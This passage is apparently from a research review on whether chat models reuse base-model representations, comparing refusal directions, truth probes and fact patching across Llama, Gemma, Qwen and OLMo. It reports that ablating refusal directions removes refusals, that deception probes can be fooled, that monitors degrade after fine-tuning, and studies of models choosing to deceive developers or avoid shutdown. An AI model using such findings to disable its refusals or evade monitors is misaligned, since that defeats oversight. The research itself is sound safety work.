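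In Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's direction controls refusal in the base model, but the base model's direction hardly affects refusal in the chat model. The apparent conflict is sharpest here, but the two results are compatible because they concern different receiving models. The asymmetry still needs explaining, including whether it means that post-training built something new.

### Harmfulness and refusal

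Researchers usually extract a refusal direction by taking the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, regardless of how the model responds. This matters little in a chat model, which refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference reflects both harm and refusal. In a base model that refuses a fifth of the harmful requests, refusal contributes much less to the difference, and most of it may come from the content of the requests.

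This matters only if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and there is good evidence that chat models do. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They found that activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and by the model's coming decision at the last token of the template after it. The evidence comes from requests the model handled wrongly. When it accepted a harmful request, activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for accepted harmless requests at the second. When it refused a harmless request, they resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for refused harmful requests at the second.

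The template tokens also affect whether a model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens that normally follow the request, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3, and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse seems to form only at those tokens, which have no special role in a base model's pretraining.

The difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and both can cause refusals. The harmfulness direction caused Llama 3 to refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

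Zhao and colleagues tested whether the directions have different effects by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. They told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A push towards refusal should favour "No", whereas a push towards seeing the request as harmful should favour "Certainly". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. This is stronger evidence than the low cosine because the two directions have opposite effects on the same word.

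Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, so the claim that a base model's "refusal direction" mostly encodes harmfulness is an inference. It fits much of the evidence. It explains the low cosine similarity in Llama-3.1-8B, and why base models' activations align with a chat model's direction on harmful requests whether or not the base model refuses them. It could also explain why the base direction induces so many refusals in the SFT model, if that model readily refuses requests that look harmful.

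The instruct model fits this explanation less well. If the base direction encoded harmfulness in a form this model could use, adding it should have produced many refusals, as Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction did in the closely related Llama 3. Du and colleagues got a refusal rate of 8 per cent. Perhaps the base direction is a weak or noisy version of harmfulness, or Meta's post-training also changed how the model uses harmfulness. Running the appended-question test in the chat model with a base model's direction would help distinguish these possibilities. If the answers moved to "Certainly" without any rise in ordinary refusals, the direction would still carry information about harm, but that information would no longer be enough to trigger a refusal.

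### Token, layer and length

For Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues' procedure selected layer 11 in all three models but different tokens: the last token of the prompt in the instruct model, the second to last in the SFT model, and the fourth from last in the base model. The base model's prompt was plain text ending in "Assistant:", so the fourth token from the end is roughly where the user's request stops. That is close to where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, whereas the instruct model's direction comes from where they found refusal. The low cosine in Llama therefore reflects differences in both position and model, and it isn't clear how much each contributes.

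A fairer comparison would extract directions at both token positions in both models and test all four. Using the same position for both models might handicap one of them, because the procedure picked the best token for each. But it scored directions by how well they produce refusals in the source model, which doesn't ensure that the two selected directions represent the same thing.

The procedure selected the same layer and the same last token in Gemma's base and chat versions, so position can't explain the Gemma result. The prompts still differed slightly because the base model received the altered template.

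The length of the vector may also matter. Du and colleagues added each difference in means without rescaling it. If a base model separates harmful from harmless requests less strongly than the chat model does, its vector is shorter and steers the chat model less, even if it points in exactly the right direction. The researchers who steered base models in 2024 avoided this problem by adjusting the steering strength.

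Ablation uses only a vector's direction, not its length. A vector that points the right way but is too short should do poorly when added and well when ablated. Qwen shows this pattern, with recovered shares of 37 per cent for addition and 89 per cent for ablation, so a short vector is a plausible explanation there. A test at several strengths could confirm it. In Gemma both shares are about 10 per cent, so adding the base direction at greater strength probably would not, alone, have made it equivalent to the chat model's own.

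### Earlier forward transfer in Llama 2

Forward transfer had looked much easier in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which extracts the direction differently. It uses multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other doesn't. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the first answer and once by the letter of the second, and the steering vector is the average difference between the activations in the two cases. For refusal, one answer declines the request and the other complies.

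This contrast avoids much of the trouble with contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Both versions contain the same request, so its harmfulness cancels out in the subtraction. The base model doesn't have to refuse anything, because the text already contains the refusal. Vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, transferred from the base version of Llama 2 7B to the chat version, with the largest effects between layers 10 and 15. The cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors generally fell with depth, apart from a peak between layers 7 and 15.

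*Comparing representation vectors*, an earlier analysis of the same two models, plotted vectors for agreeableness, myopia and sycophancy in two dimensions and found that the base and chat versions diverged from around layer 11. The layers useful for transfer therefore overlap with those where the vectors begin to separate, which is another reason not to predict steering outcomes from geometry alone.

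Du and colleagues regard the Llama 2 result as specific to its task format. This is plausible, because part of what transfers may be how a model picks between lettered options, and a model can favour the letter of a refusing answer without becoming more likely to refuse in free text. Still, the result makes it harder to conclude, when a harmful-minus-harmless direction fails, that the base model contains nothing about refusal that its chat version can use. Extracting a vector from answers in Llama-3.1-8B and testing it on free-text responses in both the base and chat versions would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

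### Why transfer can work in one direction only

Chat-to-base transfer can succeed while base-to-chat transfer fails, even if both models use the same mechanism for refusing. Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates. Both models refuse when the first coordinate is high enough, and the second represents harmfulness without directly affecting the output. Suppose also that, relative to the average harmless request, the average harmful request is at (10, 3) in the chat model and (2, 6) in the base model, so post-training has made harmful requests trigger refusal much more strongly.

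These averages are also the two directions a researcher would extract. Their cosine similarity is 38 / (10.44 × 6.32) = 0.58. In either model, adding the base direction raises the first coordinate by 2, and adding the chat direction raises it by 10, five times as much.

Ablation gives the same asymmetry. Removing the base direction from the chat model's average harmful activation changes it from (10, 3) to about (8.1, −2.7), which leaves most of the push towards refusal. Removing the chat direction from the base model's average harmful activation changes it from (2, 6) to about (−1.5, 5.0), which eliminates the push towards refusal. The chat direction therefore works in both models, while the base direction works properly only in the base model. This would be pure reweighting, since the models differ only in how strongly harmful requests trigger refusal.

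However, post-training could produce the same pattern by adding a second mechanism. Suppose the base model refuses along one direction, u, and the chat model refuses along both u and a new direction, w. The chat model's difference in means then contains both. Its u component makes it work in the base model, but removing only u from the chat model leaves w to cause refusals. Successful backward transfer and poor forward transfer could therefore occur whether post-training only strengthened the original mechanism or added a second one.

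One can tell these cases apart by adding to the base model only the part of the chat model's direction that is perpendicular to the base model's direction. In the first case, this part still has a large refusal component (8.1 in the example), so the base model should refuse more. In the second case, only w remains, and it should have little or no effect on the base model. One can also train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and measure how much of the chat direction its dictionary can reconstruct.

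### More than one refusal direction

The tests above assume that each model has one refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, draw on earlier work to describe refusal as a three-stage process. The model first detects harmful content, then builds a signal along the refusal direction, and in late layers turns that signal into the words of a refusal. They also cite Wollschläger et al. (2025), who found that refusal occupies several dimensions. If so, procedures that pick different layers and tokens in two models may return different parts of the same process.

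In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and related behaviour. These included crime, hate speech, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. Many pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and help with crimes gave nearly the same direction (0.92), while general safety and incomplete requests gave nearly perpendicular ones (0.13). This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who found similar refusal directions across categories of risk. Most of the variety appears when a model does not answer for a reason other than harm.

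Yet all eleven directions had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The directions from incomplete requests and similar cases took effect more gradually. The wording of the refusals varied most. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to trace this pattern to a small core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of latents for particular styles and topics.

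This means that even a base direction nearly perpendicular to the chat model's own could still cause refusals, which makes the weak effect of the base directions in Gemma and Llama more surprising. However, Joad and colleagues searched over strengths, up to the point where the models refused almost everything, while Du and colleagues used only the natural length. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the base directions would also have worked at a higher strength.

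Ablation results are less consistent. Du and colleagues nearly eliminated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests by removing the model's own direction. Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from the same model, extracted a few layers later and from different prompts, and found that many refusals remained, which they take as a sign of redundant paths. So the recovered share may depend as much on the choice of native direction as on the choice of base direction.

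Results from other models fit the single-direction account even less well. According to *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), ablating a chat model's own refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts in Command-R, and more weakly in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Adding the direction at its natural strength made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless prompts but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma. Low activation along the direction still predicted unsafe tool calls in every model, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But if a chat model doesn't respond to its own refusal direction, a base model's direction failing to affect it isn't evidence that post-training replaced that direction.

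## Whether the base models had already seen chat data

The 2024 steering experiments suggested that Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B refuse through much the same mechanism before and after post-training. But Google and Alibaba trained these base models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then the web contained ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, and some developers were mixing instruction data (tasks paired with good answers) into pretraining. A base model that learned from such text has in effect already had some post-training. Its refusal direction may come mostly from imitating chat assistants rather than from ordinary human writing.

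If the base models had already seen chat data, the finding that the mechanism was present before post-training still stands, since it doesn't depend on where the models learned it. Anyone who only wants a probe that works on both base and chat models can ignore the question. But the possibility casts doubt on the claim that models learn this mechanism from human text. It also limits how far the reweighting view generalises. If pretraining included chat data, it isn't surprising that post-training added little, and a base model without such data might need more.

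### Models from before ChatGPT

The 2024 experiments included Meta's LLaMA 1 7B as a control because it was too old to have learned from ChatGPT. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), over 80 per cent of LLaMA's training data came from 2017 to 2020 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its chat counterpart was Vicuna 7B v1.1, whose prompt normally begins by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant. The researchers left out this description for LLaMA 1 because it might have taught the base model how to behave, and used only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT".

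LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. It refused at most about 10 per cent of the harmless ones, since the three base models in the study averaged 3 per cent on those. But its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. In Gemma and Qwen, many of the base models' refusals read like a chat model's, as we'd expect if the newer base models had picked up ChatGPT's phrasing.

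Adding a refusal direction from either LLaMA 1 or Vicuna made LLaMA 1 refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. LLaMA 1's own direction often produced what the researchers called an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to carry it out. Such an answer can open with "I cannot" and count as a refusal even if it has nothing to do with harm.

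Ablation was much less effective. Removing either direction from LLaMA 1 did not significantly change how often it refused harmful requests. In Vicuna, removing the chat model's direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. The researchers took this as a sign that LLaMA 1's refusals may not depend on a single direction, and that post-training may have added a different mechanism.

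They did not attribute the difference to ChatGPT text alone. LLaMA 1 is also less capable than the newer models and sometimes just repeats the instruction, and pretraining methods have changed since. The base direction didn't control refusals even in LLaMA 1 itself, so its failure in Vicuna is weak evidence about post-training. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024. Ablating the base direction hardly affected refusals in either the base or the chat model. So the LLaMA 1 result may have a cause other than the absence of ChatGPT text.

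One of the researchers later tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public dataset assembled in 2020. With plain user and assistant labels, it refused 13 per cent of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. With Vicuna's introduction, it refused 100 per cent, though many of these refusals were again incompetent. The researcher reported no figure for harmless requests, so the introduction may have made Pythia refuse everything.

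Base models could plausibly learn this behaviour from human text. The researchers' best guess was that people online very often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how to". The word "assistant" may also contribute, because a base model predicts what the character in the text would write next, and a human assistant would often decline a criminal request.

Meta's pretraining data for Llama 2 ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the base model in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* was not trained on ChatGPT's output. A refusal vector from that base model still worked in the chat model. Despite the doubts about the experiment's multiple-choice format, this is the best evidence so far that a base model can learn something about refusal from older text, and that its chat version then uses what it learned. The stronger result, that ablating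 one direction removes refusals from both the base and the chat model, comes only from Gemma and Qwen.

### What the developers disclose

The refusal experiments used Qwen 1.5, which was released between the original Qwen and Qwen2. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Qwen Technical Report* that they added high-quality instruction data to the original Qwen's pretraining, citing earlier work in which this improved performance on new tasks. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they did the same for Qwen2, "similar to previous Qwen models". Qwen 1.5 therefore very probably had instruction data in its pretraining as well. This would also explain why the Qwen 1.5 base model, unlike Gemma's, had no trouble with the chat template.

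The statements about synthetic data concern later models. Qwen2's developers used existing Qwen models to filter out poor text and write new pretraining text, but did not say which versions. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2-Instruct models scored and filtered the data, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical variant generated some of it, particularly for mathematics, code and general knowledge. The Qwen2.5 base models therefore learned partly from the output of chat models.

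This doesn't show that any of the added data contained refusals. Even instruction data consisting entirely of translation, summarisation and arithmetic could make a base model treat the text after "Assistant:" as a chat assistant's reply, and the model could have learned to refuse from leaked transcripts. Both steps are plausible for Qwen 1.5, but there is no direct evidence for either.

The same doubt applies to other directions. Xu's analogy directions were much more alike between base and chat models in Qwen-2.5 than in Gemma-2. Sparse autoencoders also transfer unusually well between Qwen's base and chat models. If Qwen's pretraining already included a lot of assistant-style text, post-training had less left to change, and Qwen would be a poor basis for generalising about base models.

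For Gemma 2, Google disclosed a confound in its technical report: it filtered the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", using the same techniques as for the first Gemma. Suppose the filter removes a forum thread in which somebody asks how to build a bomb and gets an answer, but keeps a thread in which people refuse to answer the same question. Refusal is then the more likely response to such a request in the remaining text. A model could learn to refuse from this data even though people wrote all of it. ChatGPT transcripts may also have entered Gemma's web data, but we can't tell from Google's statements about filtering whether they did.

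### When directions appear during pretraining

Another approach is to look at checkpoints saved during pretraining. The research institute Ai2 publishes these for its OLMo models, along with the training data. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to track directions for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

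Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the team described a character called Alex in the third person, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the text with what Alex would do. A second model judged whether each continuation was coherent and showed the intended trait. The vector for a trait was the difference between the mean activations on passages that showed the trait and on passages that showed its opposite. For steering, the team rescaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length in the model being steered, so that no vector would fail just because it was too short. That may have happened in some of Du and colleagues' tests.

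The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may form even earlier, because the method only works on a model that can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors could steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, but its first available checkpoint is 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model.

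A direction that appears this early cannot come from instruction data that developers add near the end of pretraining. It could come from assistant transcripts scattered through the web data from the start. Those transcripts seem unlikely to be the main source for these four traits, because people in fiction and online arguments are often evil, rude or funny. Refusing a request as an AI assistant is a more specific behaviour, and the study didn't include it.

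For refusal, however, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) concludes in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that post-training largely constructed the OLMo-3-7B chat model's refusal direction and that the base model had only a weak precursor. The refusal directions of the base and chat models had a cosine similarity of 0.155. This is above chance, since the 95th percentile for random directions that match the spread of the activations was 0.070. Noisy estimates don't explain the low similarity, because directions from two halves of the 800 prompts agreed almost perfectly within each model.

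The study also tracked three directions that separate moral from neutral text. By the end of pretraining these had settled, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final pretrained form. The paper contrasts this figure with the 0.155 for refusal, but the 0.999 doesn't include the step from base to chat model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the similarity of the moral directions to 0.757, where it stayed. This is the fairer figure to compare with 0.155, and by that comparison the refusal direction still changed far more than the moral directions did.

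Reblitz-Richardson then measured the base model's refusal direction at 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining. The direction was converging on its final form, but its similarity to the chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. That stage's data doesn't seem to have moved the base model towards the chat model's way of refusing. Since all 13 checkpoints come from the last stage, they can't show when the weak precursor first appeared or what text produced it.

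The base refusal direction might still steer the chat model, since the earliest persona vectors worked despite a low cosine with their final versions. OLMo-3's chat model is also an odd choice for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests in one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests. In the smaller OLMo-2 1B, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the base model almost never refused and that a refusal direction worked from supervised fine-tuning onwards.

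Refusal looks more like a product of post-training in the OLMo models than in Gemma or Qwen. Chat data in Gemma's and Qwen's pretraining would explain the difference, but so might model size, the choice of prompts or the post-training recipe. OLMo's training data is open, but it could still contain chat data. Testing the explanation would require searching OLMo's corpus for assistant dialogues, then comparing checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on them.

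### Adding and removing text about AI

The most direct test is to pretrain otherwise identical models with different amounts of text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens or slightly more. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and documents that portray other intelligent non-human entities negatively. The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

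The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles and interviews about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar ones. Others came from textbooks that the team had deliberately not used to generate the documents.

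| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent is not strong evidence of a preference for misaligned actions. The drop to 9 per cent is a much clearer effect. It also appears on the textbook questions, which suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Training cost limited the team to one run per condition, so the smaller differences are less certain.

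Part of the effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the article questions, against 9 per cent for the model with the aligned documents. The model with the misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one, so the effect of pretraining did not always keep the same direction after post-training.

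In another test, adding the synthetic documents only in roughly the last tenth of base-model training still gave most of the benefit. A base model can therefore take many of its expectations about AI assistants from about 1 per cent of its training text. This makes it more plausible that a modest amount of instruction data or leaked transcripts could shape a refusal direction.

The experiment measured choices and didn't extract any directions, but the team has released the models, which would allow a fairly clean test of the confound. A researcher could extract refusal directions from the filtered and ordinary base models and try each in the corresponding chat model. If both transferred equally well, text about AI would not be necessary for the shared mechanism. If only the direction from the ordinary model transferred, the Gemma and Qwen results would probably be due largely to chat data.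 The researcher would first need to check the filtered corpus for pasted ChatGPT replies that never mention AI, because the blocklist targeted text about AI and could have missed them.

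## Probes for truth and stored knowledge

Text from any period contains many true and false statements, so a base model can learn to tell them apart even without chat transcripts in its training data. This makes truth a useful comparison with refusal. If post-training mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining, a truth probe should be among the easiest things to transfer to the chat model.

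### Building a truth probe

A truth probe is built from short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in China". Its direction is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the true and false statements. Du and colleagues took this method from Marks and Tegmark, who introduced it in 2024 as the mass-mean probe. Others had already found truth signals in activations, including Burns and colleagues, who did so without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

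A direction found using only statements about cities might only separate familiar pairings of city and country from odd ones. Du and colleagues therefore used six sets of 164 to 1,496 statements, each on a different subject, and trained each probe on five sets and tested it on the sixth. For Llama-3.1-8B, they took the direction from layer 12 in the base model and both chat models.

To steer, they added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, and measured how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Let P be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over the false statements, and P̃ the same average after steering. Then

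effect = (P̃ − P) / (1 − P)

An effect of 1 means that the model now calls every false statement true with full confidence. If P rises from −0.9 to 0.8, for instance, the effect is 1.7/1.9, or 0.89. A matching formula covers true statements that the researchers push towards "FALSE". These are the results for the instruct model:

| Test set | Accuracy, instruct model's own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
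|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe is more accurate on three sets and less accurate on the other three. Its largest shortfall is on animal classes, where it gets about four more of the 164 statements wrong. The steering effects differ by at most 0.04, so the recovered share is between about 96 and 106 per cent. In the same pair of models, the base refusal direction recovered 8 per cent when Du and colleagues added it.

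The truth results for the SFT model are just as close, and so are those for Mistral-7B and its instruct version. Du and colleagues excluded the Mistral SFT model because it did no better than guessing on these statements.

The probe trained on the base model correctly classified 81 per cent of statements about cities in the base model and 96 per cent in the instruct model. Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction. Alternatively, the probe's fixed threshold may have suited the instruct model better.

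### Patching stored facts

In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find where the models store the facts they need for these judgements. They paired statements of equal length that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its activation at every token and layer. They then ran it on the false statement, replacing a single activation with the saved one from the same token and layer, and recorded log(P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)). If the answer shifts towards "TRUE", the replaced activation carries information that the answer depends on. They repeated this for every token and layer to map where that information is, and averaged the maps over all the pairs in a set (238 for the cities).

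The maps have three active areas: the subject, the object and the last token. The object is the same word in both statements, so an effect there means attention has already carried information about the subject there. The maps for Llama's base and instruct models correlate at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets in this experiment. One dataset consists of facts from the Tülu data used to train the SFT model, so the result also holds for facts that came up in post-training. The lowest correlation with the SFT model is 0.979. Mistral's results are similar except on one dataset, where the SFT model called most false statements true even without patching.

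These correlations make the maps look more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so agreement about unimportant positions raises the score. Individual positions still differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the pattern would also appear in any model that can do the task, because replacing the subject's activation in the earliest layer is nearly the same as replacing the word, and replacing the last token's activation in the final layer is nearly the same as replacing the answer. The agreement is more informative in the middle layers, where information about the subject moves to later tokens.

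Patching between models is a stronger test because it shows whether one model can use the other's activations. Du and colleagues saved activations from the base model's run on the true statement and inserted them into the chat model's run on the false one, then swapped the models' roles. Patching from base to chat almost always worked, but patching from chat to base often failed to change the base model's answer. The team published these results as heat maps without a success rate, so it isn't clear how often patching from chat to base failed.

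### The opposite of the refusal pattern

For stored facts, transfer works from base to chat but often fails from chat to base. Refusal in Gemma 2 9B shows the opposite pattern, with transfer working from chat to base but barely from base to chat.

The chat model can use factual representations patched in from the base model, so it evidently reuses the base model's mechanism for reading them. Patching in the other direction can fail, from which Du and colleagues infer that post-training also developed new knowledge representations. That is plausible, but patching copies the whole activation, including anything else that post-training changed at that token. The fact could still be represented in its old form while one of those other changes disrupts the base model. Copying only the part of the activation that distinguishes the true statement from the false one would separate these explanations.

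The refusal pattern is ambiguous too, since post-training could have produced it by strengthening an existing mechanism or by adding a second one. Both asymmetries are therefore compatible with a mixture of reuse and addition, though the addition would show up in different places. For facts, the chat model's activations contain something that the base model can't read, whereas its refusal behaviour depends on something that the base model's refusal direction doesn't capture.

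The comparison isn't quite fair, because one experiment copied whole activations and the other added or ablated a single direction. The truth direction is easier to compare with the refusal direction, and it transfers almost perfectly from base to chat. Part of the difference between the two directions may come from how they are extracted. A base model stores facts such as Paris being in France about as well as its chat version does, so true and false statements give a clean difference in means in both. Harmful requests give a much less clean refusal direction in a model that refuses only a fifth of them.

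### Judging statements and telling the truth

The steering and patching prompts begin with four labeled examples, two true and two false, and end with a new statement followed by "This statement is:". The examples help a base model do the task, but they also steer both models toward the same narrow task, which could hide differences in how they would handle the statement without the examples.

The prompts may also have affected what the probes learned. Du and colleagues say in the main text that they took the truth direction from the end of such a four-example prompt, but in the appendix they say they used the bare statements. At the end of the four-example prompt, the model is about to produce "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction might partly represent the coming word. A direction from bare statements is better evidence of a shared representation of truth, because the model isn't about to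 give an answer. None of the six probe sets consists of negated statements, and Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions of activation space instead of one.

The facts are also easy. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, show that on several public datasets a probe is close to its maximum score after only 32 labelled examples. They built harder pairs from Wikidata by swapping an answer for one that is true of someone else, so that "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes a claim about the Marine Corps. With a million examples, the probe error (1 − AUROC) was still 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). A probe from the base model that matches the chat model's own probe on capital cities could do worse than it on these harder facts. In OLMo-3, post-training lowered the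 error of truth probes at every number of labels, which suggests that truth becomes easier to read, but this doesn't show whether a probe from the base model would still work on the chat model.

A model can represent a claim as false and assert it anyway, so a monitor for lying has to detect more than whether the text is true. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes trained on examples in which the system prompt told the model to deceive, though the model had answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of them. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it hadn't, so it was detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Since a base model and its chat version can read the same instruction, a probe like this might transfer well without detecting lies in either.

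Some evidence about transfer comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which directions that detected the trigger transferred between such models when they shared a base model, even if their hidden goals differed, but not when their base models differed. This is what we'd expect if fine-tuned models inherit their coordinates from the base model, but both the source and target models had already been trained to misbehave.

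### Other properties through post-training

Several recent studies track a property through post-training by extracting a new direction at each stage. This measures how a representation develops, but it doesn't test whether a direction from an earlier stage still works.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They computed a direction as the difference in means over 16 pairs of prompts, one with "You are talking to a real user:" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They tested whether this direction separates real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. In OLMo-3, it already separated them in the base model and did so better after SFT, with little change in later stages. The base direction's cosine similarity with the later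 ones was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. The directions from the post-trained stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other.

A cosine of 0.72 may be ordinary for OLMo-3-7B. Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions changed about as much between its base and chat versions, and the refusal direction changed far more.

Steering along the evaluation direction made the models mention more often that they were being tested, and this effect grew at each stage of training. Heidari and colleagues scaled the steering vector to the typical length of each model's activations, so a longer vector doesn't explain the growth. The direction hardly moved after SFT, but its effect on the output kept changing, as the reweighting view predicts.

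It is less certain that the direction represents evaluation. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes classified more than 94 per cent of ordinary requests as evaluations when they were formatted like benchmark questions. The user conversations and benchmark questions in the OLMo-3 test also differ in format, so a base model could separate them by format alone.

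A direction can also stay similar across training stages while its relation to another direction changes. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studied how a model checks claims posted by people whose jobs differ in status. A probe could read the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage, and the status direction kept a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.76 with its base version in the deep layers. In the base model, the status direction pointed slightly away from the "false" direction (cosine −0.24), and the model was a little lenient towards lower-status posters. From SFT onwards, the negative cosine disappeared and the leniency turned into slight suspicion. The behavioural effect is small, but testing only whether the status probe still worked would not have revealed the change.

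Probe accuracy tends to improve most during SFT. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of a probe for information given earlier in the prompt rose from 0.787 in the OLMo-2-7B base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. The model's failures to recall that information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 attempts. When a related model was trained with reinforcement learning on code, recall fell from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. That model seems to have become worse at using information that its activations still contained.

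Du and colleagues compared "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first, in base and post-trained models. Of the ten they selected from the last layer of each model, eight to ten were the same in both versions. They conclude that these neurons don't explain why chat models are more confident. However, they compared only the neurons' weights, so their result doesn't rule out a change in how strongly the neurons fire, like the one in Lee and colleagues' toxicity study.

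### Where old probes stop working

Probes for harmful requests still work well after ordinary post-training. When Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to the developers' own chat models, AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027 on XSTest and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on OR-Bench. But Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found frequent failures after much lighter training. He trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. The original probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of cases, and in 54 per cent with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a compressed model. Compression alone rarely harmed the probes.

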